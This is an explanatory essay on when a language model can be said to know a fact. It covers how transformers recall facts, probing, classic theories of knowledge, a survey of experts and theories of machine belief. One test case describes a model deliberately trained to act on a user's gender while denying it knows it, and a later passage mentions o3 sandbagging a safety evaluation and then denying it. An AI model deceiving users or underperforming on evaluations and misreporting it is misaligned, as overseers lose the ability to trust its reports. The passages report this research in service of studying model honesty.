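# When does a language model know a fact that is stored in its weights or stated in its prompt?

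## Information in a model's weights and in its prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. Many of its answers are statements of fact, such as where a band first played or which company makes a certain bus. A fact can come from the model's weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. It can also come from the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when it answers and may include a document that states the fact. A fact can be present in either place and still not appear in the answer. Whether the model then knows the fact depends partly on what happens inside the program and partly on what "know" means.

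### From prompt to answer

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. Developers train a model by running it over text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Further training on example conversations and human preferences turns the result into a chatbot. Developers do not type facts into the weights, and no one can simply look them up there afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, even the developers do not understand how a model does most of what it does.

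Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built from a stack of layers. For each token the model starts with a fixed list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. The list as it stands at a given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer makes two additions to it. The attention part gathers information from other positions in the text, in these models only from earlier ones, and it is the only part that moves information between tokens. The second part, known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's hidden state separately. If *h* is the hidden state, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output, then at layer *l*:

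*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Because of sampling, the model can give different answers to the same question.

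Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, traces how an idealised transformer processes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", which does not contain the word "basketball". An attention step carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two into a single feature that stands for the person. Other weights in the same MLP link this feature to what training associated with him, such as playing basketball and the Chicago Bulls, and add those associations to the hidden state. In the simplest version, one weight makes the link. Another attention step carries the result to the position of "plays", and the model gives "basketball" a high probability.

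The weights store the link between Jordan and basketball at all times, even when the model is processing a recipe. The prompt activates this link, and the hidden states represent it while the model processes the text. The model then outputs a set of probabilities, from which a word is chosen. If the prompt had included the sentence "Michael Jordan plays basketball" a few lines earlier, attention could have copied the word "basketball" from there. Attention would still have relied on the weights to do this, but the fact itself would have been in the prompt.

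Real models spread features over many numbers, but experiments support this outline. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took about 1,200 factual prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, and blocked attention from the final token to selected earlier ones. Blocking the words that name the subject, in the middle and upper layers, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which indicate which fact about the subject is needed, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and did so at earlier layers. They also translated hidden states at the last token of the subject's name back into vocabulary. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J yielded "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", which are not in the name and came from the weights.

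The weights involved in recalling a fact vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated such experiments on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the early MLP layers contributed most to recalling a fact, as earlier work had found, while in models based on Qwen the early attention layers contributed more. Layers can also play different roles within one model. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) identifies a late attention layer that responds mainly to the subject and a first MLP layer that responds to the relation, for instance whether the sentence is about someone's citizenship or what they perform. Claims that a model holds a fact in its weights are therefore much safer than claims about where in the weights it is held.

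### Carrying, encoding, using and reporting a fact

Twenty rings in a tree stump carry the information that the tree was twenty years old, whether or not anyone counts them. In this sense, one state of the world carries information about another by indicating it. Philosophers who use the word this way tie information to truth. The essay *Epistemology & Information* points out that the sentence "Pigs can fly" means that pigs can fly, but nothing can carry the information that they can, because they can't. Carrying information is less than knowing, since the tree carries information about its age but doesn't know it. Nothing in the tree works differently because something registered twenty rings rather than nineteen.

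A library book comes a little closer to knowing a fact. Suppose a history of British pop says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The book holds the fact in words, and a reader who finds the page can come to know it. But the book cannot answer a question, and if the printer had set the wrong club, the book would hold the false sentence in the same way. Some philosophers think the comparison with books fits language models rather well. Millière and Buckner describe a view called bibliotechnism, due to Lederman and Mahowald, on which a model is a cultural technology whose outputs inherit their meaning from the human writing it learned from. Unlike a book, though, a model has machinery that takes a question and returns an answer. Accounts of knowledge will differ mainly on how much that machinery must do before the model counts as a knower rather than a well-indexed book.

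Four relations between a model and a fact need separate names. A state of the model *carries information* about a fact when it indicates the fact, as a tree's rings indicate its age. The model *encodes* a fact when a stated method recovers the fact from it. A claim that a model encodes a fact must state the method, because another method may not recover the same fact. For example, researchers may give the model the opening of an encyclopedia article and check whether it completes a sentence correctly, or they may examine its hidden states instead of its output.

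The usual tool for examining hidden states is a probe, a small classifier. To build one that detects correct answers, researchers run the model on many question-answer pairs already labeled correct or incorrect. They record the hidden state for each pair at some layer and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, that separates the correct pairs from the incorrect ones. Then they test the formula on new questions. If it still separates correct answers from incorrect ones, this indicates that the hidden states contain information about which answers are correct. A probe can only score the answers it is given and does not produce any.

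A successful probe also doesn't show that the model *uses* what the probe finds. A model uses a fact when the fact affects what it then computes and outputs. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are". A probe may detect in the hidden states that the subject is plural, but this could be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To find out, researchers erase only the information about grammatical number from the hidden states. In one such experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been relying on that information.

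Finally, a model *reports* a fact when it states the fact in its output, either because someone asks or because the fact is relevant. To *recall* a fact is to report it in answer to a question when the weights encode it and the prompt does not contain it. A model can also report a fact that its weights do not encode, by copying it from the prompt or by guessing correctly.

### Truth and luck

Most theories of knowledge agree that someone knows something only if it is true and they are not right by luck. A model that names the wrong capital therefore does not know the capital, however strongly its weights encode the mistake. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, but even then it does not know the answer.

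*Skepticism, Information, and Closure* (Jäger, 2004) summarises the philosopher Fred Dretske's well-known theory that someone knows something if and only if they believe it and the information that it is so causes or sustains the belief. On this theory, neither the tree nor the guesser knows, because the tree has the information but no belief, and the information did not produce any true belief the guesser may have.

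For language models, the truth condition is usually easy to check against a reference work. Luck is harder to rule out, because the program may choose its words at random and one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Theories disagree about whether knowledge also requires belief, whether the knower must have reasons, and how widely the knower must be able to apply the fact.

### Four test cases

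Four situations recur in the chapters that follow, each with one fact attached. In all of them the fact is true.

Case 1 is a fact that the model answers in one direction only. When asked where Oasis played their first gig, the model answers that it was the Boardwalk, but it cannot name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Neither prompt contains information that would help. The case is awkward because one event in Manchester answers both questions. The example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), and the general pattern is known as the reversal curse.

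In Case 2, a probe ranks the right answer first but the model never outputs it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in 1,000 samples, but when the researchers added it to the candidates, a probe on the model's hidden states scored it highest. The samples did include "Volvo", which is also correct, whereas Case 2 supposes that no correct wording ever appears. That supposition is only a slight idealisation, because in the same experiments about 7 percent of questions on average met it and the probe still ranked the right answer first.

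In an invented example of Case 3, the prompt contains a notice that a museum now closes at four on Sundays. When someone asks for the Sunday closing time, the correct answer in the prompt has no effect, and the model answers five, the time given on older web pages in its training text. Something similar happens in logical puzzles. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can have a general procedure for drawing conclusions from premises, and that conflicting knowledge in its weights can override that procedure.

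Case 4 is a fact that the model acts on and then omits or denies. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about topics such as health and lifestyle as if the user were female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The trained model chose the answer appropriate for a woman about as reliably as a model without this training whose prompt states the user's gender. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The researchers trained the denial deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself. The model also treats every user as a woman, so it would be wrong about a man. Case 4 therefore assumes that the user is in fact a woman, as in the training data.

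The cases differ in how far the model gets from encoding a fact to reporting it.

| Case | Where the fact is | Encoded, and by what method | Used | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Oasis and the Boardwalk | Weights | Yes, by asking for the club | For one question, not for its reverse | In one direction |
| 2. The maker of the Volvo B58 | Weights | Yes, by a probe | Not shown | Never |
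| 3. The museum's closing time | Prompt | Unknown; nobody has examined the hidden states | Not in this answer | No |
| 4. The user's gender | Weights | Yes, by its effect on other answers | Yes | Omitted or denied |

### Why the verdict matters

A model can give the same wrong answer because its weights lack a fact or because it fails to recall one they contain, and the two problems need different remedies. If the weights lack the fact about the Boardwalk, Calderon and colleagues recommend changes to the first stage of training, such as more data or a larger model. If the weights contain it but the model fails to recall it, they suggest working on the later stages, which often improve how a model uses what it already encodes. A developer who wrongly assumes the fact is missing may pay for a lot of training data that adds little.

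Another remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. This can help with the Boardwalk whether the fact is missing from the weights or is stored there but the model fails to produce it. A better search also helps when the museum's notice never reached the prompt. It doesn't help in Case 3 as described, where the notice was already in the prompt but the model's answer didn't reflect it.

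Neither more data nor better retrieval would correct the dishonesty in Case 4, where the model falsely says it has no information about the user's gender. The same statement would be accurate from a model that had none. Cywiński and colleagues consider access to what a model knows but does not say important for safety, and they mention a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Checking honesty requires some standard for what a model knew at the time, and Case 2 shows how much the choice of standard can matter. If a high probe score is enough for knowledge, Gemma knew better when it answered "BMW", and it is at least questionable whether the answer was honest. If a high score is not enough, Gemma was simply mistaken about the bus.

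## What standard theories of knowledge require of a language model

Philosophers developed the standard theories of knowledge with people in mind, largely by asking how knowing something differs from merely happening to be right. Most of these theories start from a true belief and disagree about what else knowledge requires. To apply them to a language model, we have to ask whether its correct answers meet that further requirement and whether it has beliefs at all. It is easiest to start with the first question and assume for now that a model believes whatever it confidently answers.

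### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

The traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* presents it, sets three conditions for a person S to know a proposition p. Together they are enough for knowledge:

1. the proposition must be true;
2. S must believe it;
3. S's belief must be justified.

The same entry calls it a "convenient fiction" that most philosophers in history accepted this analysis, but much of the twentieth-century debate did begin from it. The third condition, justification, rules out lucky guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, the belief only has to have the property of being justified. S doesn't need to have argued for it or be able to. Most people can't say where they learned that Lima is the capital of Peru, but they still know it.

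By this standard, a model that can't cite a source for the Boardwalk might still be justified, for instance because it learned the fact from reliable text during training. A fluent explanation doesn't guarantee justification, because it may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Evidence can also remove a justification, for example when a misleading document in the prompt contradicts an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

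In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

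A model can end up in Smith's position. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes on Sundays, and a search program puts a notice in the prompt from a museum of the same name in another city. Both museums happen to close at four, so the model's answer of "four" is true. A normally trustworthy document supports the answer, but it is correct only by coincidence. The model would still get full marks on a test that scores answers as right or wrong.

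### Reliability, tracking and ability

Since 1963, philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any has succeeded. Three of these repairs would require quite different tests of a model.

According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman did most to develop, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't say anything in its defence. This is probably the standard theory most favourable to machines, since researchers can measure how often a model is right. But it is unclear which process they should measure. A model might name 98 percent of capitals correctly when the question is plain and 60 percent when the wording is odd. If it answers an oddly worded question about Germany's capital, it is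 using a process of answering questions and also a process of answering oddly worded questions about capitals, and reliabilism by itself doesn't settle which of the two counts. A reliable process can also produce a true belief by coincidence. Reading notices is a reliable way to learn closing times, but the model with the wrong museum's notice still got the right time by luck.

Robert Nozick's tracking theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), deals with that case. It drops justification and asks what the believer would have believed if things had been different. S knows that p when p is true, S believes it, and two further conditions hold:

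- if p were false, S would not believe that p;
- if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe that p.

Nozick adds that S must use the same method throughout. The model given the other museum's notice fails the first condition, that S would not believe the claim if it were false. If the model's own museum closed at five, the notice would still list four as the closing time, and the model would still output four.

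Facts in the weights are harder to judge this way. If Germany had kept Bonn as its capital after reunification, the training text would have said so, and a model trained on it would presumably answer "Bonn". But if the capital had moved last week, after training ended, the model would still answer "Berlin". A person who hadn't seen the news would make the same mistake, so it can't be a reason to deny knowledge only to models. But a model stays out of date for longer, until its developers retrain it or someone puts a newer document in the prompt.

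Virtue theories hold that a knower gets things right through ability, as an archer hits a target through skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. For Ernest Sosa, the ability can be any stable quality that yields more truth than error. A model could have such an ability, and experiments can test for it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that removes questions a model still answers correctly when a critical part of the question is missing. If a model says "Berlin" when the prompt no longer mentions Germany, its success with the full prompt depends little on any ability to recall capitals. Linda Zagzebski holds that an intellectual virtue also includes a motive, the desire to reach the truth, so on her account a model would need something like motives before it could know anything.

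### Knowledge without an analysis

Philosophers searched for a fourth condition for decades without finding an analysis that most of them accept. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson concluded that no such analysis exists. He treats knowing as a basic mental state that a person can have only towards true propositions. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are specific ways of knowing. He then explains belief in terms of knowledge, roughly as treating a proposition as if one knew it.

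Williamson's view provides no checklist for knowledge, but a model's behaviour could be evidence that it knows a fact if knowledge explains that behaviour better than true belief does. His example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond. The burglar's persistence is better explained by his knowing that there was a diamond in the house than by his truly believing it. If he had believed it only because someone had told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed, his belief that there was a diamond in the house would still have been true, but he might have given up after finding nothing under the bed. A comparable model would keep a correct answer when a user offered a plausible but bad reason to abandon it. Williamson also holds that knowing is a state of mind, so his view is of limited help to someone who thinks models know things but have no minds.

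### Five definitions rewritten for models

Fierro and colleagues rewrote five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions on a language model. On their account, a model *believes* a proposition when it gives that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

| Name | The model knows p if and only if | Philosopher they cite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true and the model believes⁺ p | Sartwell |
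| j-knowledge (justified) | p is true, the model believes p, and its inference to p is partly interpretable | Nozick |
| g-knowledge (*sui generis*, of its own kind) | its "knowledge bank" includes p | Williamson |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Zagzebski |
| p-knowledge (prediction) | it probably tb-knows p and also the relevant propositions that believing p leads it to believe | Austin |

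The plus sign in the first row stands for a stricter kind of belief. A model believes⁺ p when it believes p, believes every proposition that follows logically from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false. Philosophers say that belief meeting the second requirement is closed under entailment.

A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a common inconsistency. Much research on facts in language models follows a 2019 protocol under which one correct completion is enough for knowledge, so this model would count as knowing the capital.

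A model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and another with "Hamburg" doesn't tb-know that Berlin is the capital. Both sentences ask for the same fact, so the answers should agree. The second answer suggests that the model doesn't believe something that follows from "Berlin is the capital of Germany". If the model also believes that Germany has only one capital, "Hamburg" implies that Berlin is not the capital, which breaks the consistency requirement as well. A more awkward problem is that the definition of belief applies to a proposition, whereas researchers measure confidence for a particular wording. Here the model has high confidence in one wording of the proposition and low confidence in another, and the definition gives no rule for combining them.

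The same model may well j-know that Berlin is the capital. The researchers' protocol for j-knowledge requires high confidence in the true statement, plus either training text that clearly states it or a sound chain of reasoning that leads to it. Text that names Berlin as the capital is common, and the protocol doesn't require testing a second wording. To establish v-knowledge, someone would have to find out what caused each answer. P-knowledge depends on how often the model answers wrongly. The appendix suggests a probability of 0.95 as a possible threshold, so a model that said "Hamburg" for one wording in a hundred could pass, while a model that said it for half the wordings would fail. If the knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs, the model g-knows both that the capital is Berlin and that it is Hamburg.

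In a small test, Fierro and colleagues examined whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The researchers concluded that it j-knows and p-knows that platypuses are mammals but doesn't tb-know it, because its answers about eggs contradict it. This is a rather harsh reading of "mammals do not lay eggs", which people say as a general truth with exceptions, just as they say that birds fly. When the researchers asked the model to explain step by step, it stated that monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, are mammals that lay eggs.

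Closure under entailment is also a far stronger requirement than the idea behind it. Crispin Sartwell, whom the researchers cite for that idea, wrote that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without having some related beliefs. Closure requires believing everything that follows from a belief. Every truth of logic follows from any proposition, so a model or person that believes⁺ anything would have to believe every truth of logic, including those that nobody has proved. Taken literally, this means that nobody has ever tb-known anything. The researchers accept that a tester can only sample the consequences, but the verdict then depends a good deal on which ones the tester picks.

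Two of the names in the table need correcting. Nozick did not define knowledge as justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues cite a reprint from the book in which he proposed the tracking theory, which has no justification condition. They also present Gettier as challenging Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper appeared eighteen years before that book, and its targets included A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm. Removing Nozick's name would not affect the j-knowledge definition, but his actual theory is missing from the list. None of the five definitions depends on what the model would have answered if the fact had been different.

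Fierro and colleagues make a more serious error about Williamson. They call his view relativist and write that it makes the truth of p relative to the agent. But Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood, and he doesn't let truth vary from one agent to another. The label may come from the essay they cite, which discusses contextualism, the view that the standard for "knows" shifts with the speaker's situation. Contextualists don't think that facts such as which city is Germany's capital shift with it too. The error carries over into g-knowledge, which has no truth condition. The logic they sketch for it explicitly drops the rule that whatever is known is true. A model would therefore g-know a falsehood in its knowledge bank, which Williamson would reject.

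### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed people in philosophy and computer science. They recruited through mailing lists in both fields, research groups and their own contacts at other universities. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and the survey took about five minutes. Fierro and colleagues report 100 respondents in the abstract but 105 in the results. Of the 105, about 53 identified as philosophers and 38 as computer scientists.

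Respondents first rated their own understanding of language models and of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. They then read a story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Next, they rated five statements about what it means to know this, which expressed the five definitions in everyday words, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement. The last rows come from separate questions about language models.

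| Definition or question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
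| Can they have it in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists surveyed denied that non-human entities can know things. The question deliberately allowed for animals, so we can infer little about machines from the answers. Respondents were more evenly split on whether knowledge needs a separate definition for non-humans. Among philosophers, 33 percent said yes and 30 percent said no, while among computer scientists 44 percent said yes and 34 percent said no.

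With groups this small, the gap between 47 and 57 percent agreement on j-knowledge could easily be chance. The gap between 11 and 34 percent on whether models know things now is less likely to be chance, though 11 percent of the philosophers is only about six people. People who answer a mailing-list survey about knowledge and language models may also differ from colleagues who ignore it. The wording probably affected some results. The statement for tb-knowledge left out closure under entailment, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" made people less likely to accept p-knowledge. The rejection of g-knowledge isn't evidence against Williamson's view, because that definition is so different from it.

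The researchers suggest that the two professions disagree about models because they prefer different definitions. That is plausible, but the published figures don't establish it, because they only compare the two professions and not each person's preferred definition with the same person's verdict on models. The survey is also from 2024, so its answers about models "now" concern systems that are well out of date. Counting opinions also can't settle which definition is correct. The survey is still a warning for anyone who writes that a model "knows" something, because about half of the philosophers who answered would have objected to the claim.

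### Does a model believe anything?

All of this assumes that a confident answer is a belief. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a confident answer from a model by itself is not. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the model is really being asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. It handles "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" in the same way and continues with "the Shire". The first continuation states a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel, but that difference matters only to the people who read them.

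Shanahan imagines Alice, who asks both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask someone, or argue the point and change his mind, but the bare model behind the chatbot can do none of these things. It may "know" that the word "Burundi" tends to follow certain other words, which is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan accepts that the model encodes or contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he denies that it has beliefs, because he thinks belief requires the ability to revise what one holds in light of evidence from the world.

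Shanahan's conclusion depends on the system. Shanahan thinks that attributing beliefs to the bare model is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. Attributing them to a whole chatbot makes sense, but is still false if the chatbot is simple. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the point was about how to use the word "belief", and that the word fits better as a system gains abilities such as taking in images, fetching web pages, running code and eventually moving about in a physical or virtual world. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a particular pot is full of water, but a robot with a language model inside it might. Many current assistants already look things up and run code, so they are some way above the chatbot in the Burundi example on Shanahan's scale.

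In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) apply the justified-true-belief analysis and conclude that models meet none of its conditions, so that ascribing human-like knowledge to them is a category mistake. But they define belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have, so their conclusion follows whatever the model does, and someone who doubts the definition has no reason to accept the conclusion. They concede that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in machines, but do not examine the alternatives to justified true belief.

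A common reply to Shanahan disputes the claim that predicting tokens is all a language model does. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer this claim from the fact that developers trained the model to predict tokens. The training target doesn't determine what machinery a model develops to reach it, and later training on human preferences changes the target too. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that this later stage can select for internal states that help make answers factually accurate, so that those states acquire the function of representing the world. Shanahan had already responded to a similar argument by saying that such training only shifts the question to which words human raters would approve of. The disagreement therefore depends on how closely the raters' approval follows the truth, which surely varies by subject. Raters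 can easily check the name of a capital city, but most of them couldn't check a difficult proof.

Other philosophers, called functionalists, define belief by its role in the larger system. On their view, a state is a belief if evidence changes it, it combines with other beliefs, and it guides action along with desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies a range of theories of belief to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to keep records and plans in ordinary language and act on them. On many of these theories, such agents can have beliefs. A notable exception is psychofunctionalism, which takes the role of belief from the scientific psychology of humans. A machine built so differently from humans may not have states that fill that role. The argument concerns agents with memory and plans, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model that answers one question and stops.

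Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher. For each case they made 16 different requests. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, a degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

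logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where *a* = 1 means that the model says yes, and logit turns a probability *x* into log-odds, log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The researchers fitted α and β separately for each kind of request. The ratio of the two fixes how strong the belief must be before yes becomes the likelier response, and β fixes how sharply the responses switch.

For each new case, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, which is some evidence that the responses depended on only one.

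This is good evidence that the best models behave consistently across framings, which critics have often denied. It is more limited evidence of belief, because a simple formula that compared a patient's calculated risk with a threshold would pass the same test, and few people would say that the formula believes the patient is ill. The details of each case were also in the prompt, and a model could weigh those consistently and still answer "Boardwalk" in one direction and fail in the other. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is the right account of belief.

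Other results point to less stable beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same predictive definition but warns that a change of prompt shifts a model's beliefs far more easily than an animal's or a person's, partly because models readily treat a description of a situation as a role to play. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models became confident when they received evidence that supported the right answer, but irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, gave models observations that clashed with basic scientific facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept the basic fact about 80 percent of the time when asked to choose the best explanation, but often gave it up when asked which statement to revise. GPT-4, for example, preferred to revise the claim that the kidney is in the abdomen rather than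 accept that someone had made a mistake. These models were much older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, and the newer results suggest that at least some of this inconsistency fades as models improve.

Millière and Buckner report a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who look for belief in a model's internal states. To count as belief-like, a state must track the truth, fit logically with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein think current measurement methods don't meet this standard. Failure to find such a state would therefore be hard to interpret, because the method could be at fault.

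Knowledge may not require belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described a student who insists that he never learned any English history and then answers several questions about it correctly, convinced that he is guessing. Radford thought that the student knows the answers, because he once learned them, but doesn't believe them. David Armstrong replied that the student does believe them and just doesn't realise it. If Radford is right, a model could know a country's capital without believing anything. But Radford's student gives the correct answers because he learned them, so the example is no reason to think that a model knows a fact that it stores but never gives as an answer.

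### The four test cases

The verdicts in the table below are for a system that can have beliefs, with its answers and other behaviour used as the guide to what it believes. On Shanahan's view, a bare model has no beliefs, so it would not have knowledge under any theory that requires belief.

| Theory | 1. Oasis, one direction only | 2. Volvo bus, probe only | 3. Museum notice, ignored | 4. User's gender, used and denied |
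| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if the source was good | No | No | Unclear |
| Reliabilism | Yes, for the process that answers | No | No | Depends on who the users are |
| Nozick's tracking | Yes, by the method that answers | No | No | No |
| Virtue (Sosa) | Yes, if by recall and not by guessing | No | No | No |
| Williamson | No test given | Probably not | No | No, if the user could easily have been a man |

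The model in Case 1 has a fairly good claim to knowledge on most of these theories, because it gives the right club when asked about Oasis and most of them consider only how it came to that belief. Its failure to answer the reverse question looks like a failure to use a belief it has, as when someone recognizes a face but can't recall the name. The model lacks tb-knowledge, however, because the answer to the reverse question follows from the fact and the model doesn't produce it. Nozick's theory could also imply that the model doesn't know the fact if the method were "answering questions about where Oasis first played" in either direction, since that method fails half the time.

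In Case 2, Gemma's behaviour suggests that it believes BMW makes the bus. A probe can rank the right answer first without the model believing it. On theories that require belief, Gemma therefore doesn't know the right answer, regardless of justification or reliability. Someone could reply that the hidden state is itself a belief that never reaches the output. But the state would then have to do something in the model besides being readable, and the experiment with Gemma didn't test whether it does. Accounts on which knowledge is information available for use start from the same condition but don't require belief.

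Case 3 shows why philosophers distinguish having good evidence for a belief from basing the belief on that evidence. The notice in the prompt gives the model an excellent reason to answer "four", but it answers "five", so it doesn't know when the museum closes. Similarly, a visitor who walks past the sign at the door without reading it doesn't know the closing time.

The theories disagree about Case 4. If we judge the model's beliefs by what it says about the user, it has no belief about the user's gender. If we judge them by what guides its health and lifestyle advice, it correctly believes that the user is a woman, and some philosophers would call this tacit knowledge. But after its training the model would believe the same of a man, so its belief fails Nozick's first condition and doesn't come from an ability to tell women from men. For a reliabilist, the answer depends on who uses the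 model, because the process is never wrong if all the users are women, as in the training data. So on at least two standard theories, what Cywiński and colleagues call secret knowledge is only a true belief. Their comparison model, whose prompt stated the user's gender, does better on the same theories, because a different prompt would have given it a different belief.

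## Knowledge as information available for use

Another approach starts from information rather than belief, and holds that someone knows a fact if they possess the information and can use it to guide what they do. This suits language models, because researchers can test what a model does with a fact without first settling whether it has beliefs. The word "can" is the difficulty, because someone may be able to use information for one action but not another, and anyone with enough time can use a great deal of information.

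### Why possessing information is not enough

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker came to this question through a problem about logic. He describes a person's belief state as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. If *B* is that set and [*p*] is the set of worlds in which *p* is true, then:

S believes *p* if and only if *B* ⊆ [*p*]

S believes *p* when *p* is true in every world in S's belief state. If S believes *p* and *p* entails *q*, then *q* is also true in all of those worlds, so S believes *q* too, however long the proof. Mathematical truths are true in all possible worlds, so S believes all of them. On this definition, a first-year student would believe Fermat's Last Theorem before hearing of it. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it is the same difficulty that made tb-knowledge impossible for anyone.

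Stalnaker had a reason to keep the model despite this result. As Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, he thinks of a belief as a state that, under good conditions, people are in only if the world is a certain way. Similarly, if tree rings indicate that a tree was twenty years old, they thereby indicate that its age was an even number. Information of this kind includes all its logical consequences, so a theory of what information someone has explains rather little about what they can do with it.

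One of the two parts of Stalnaker's answer treats ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what a sentence expresses. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of someone out walking in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They are sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so they lack information about the Fahrenheit scale. Stalnaker saw that this explanation was not enough. A logic student can know what the axioms express and know the rules of inference, yet fail to recognise most of the theorems, even though their truth follows from what the student knows.

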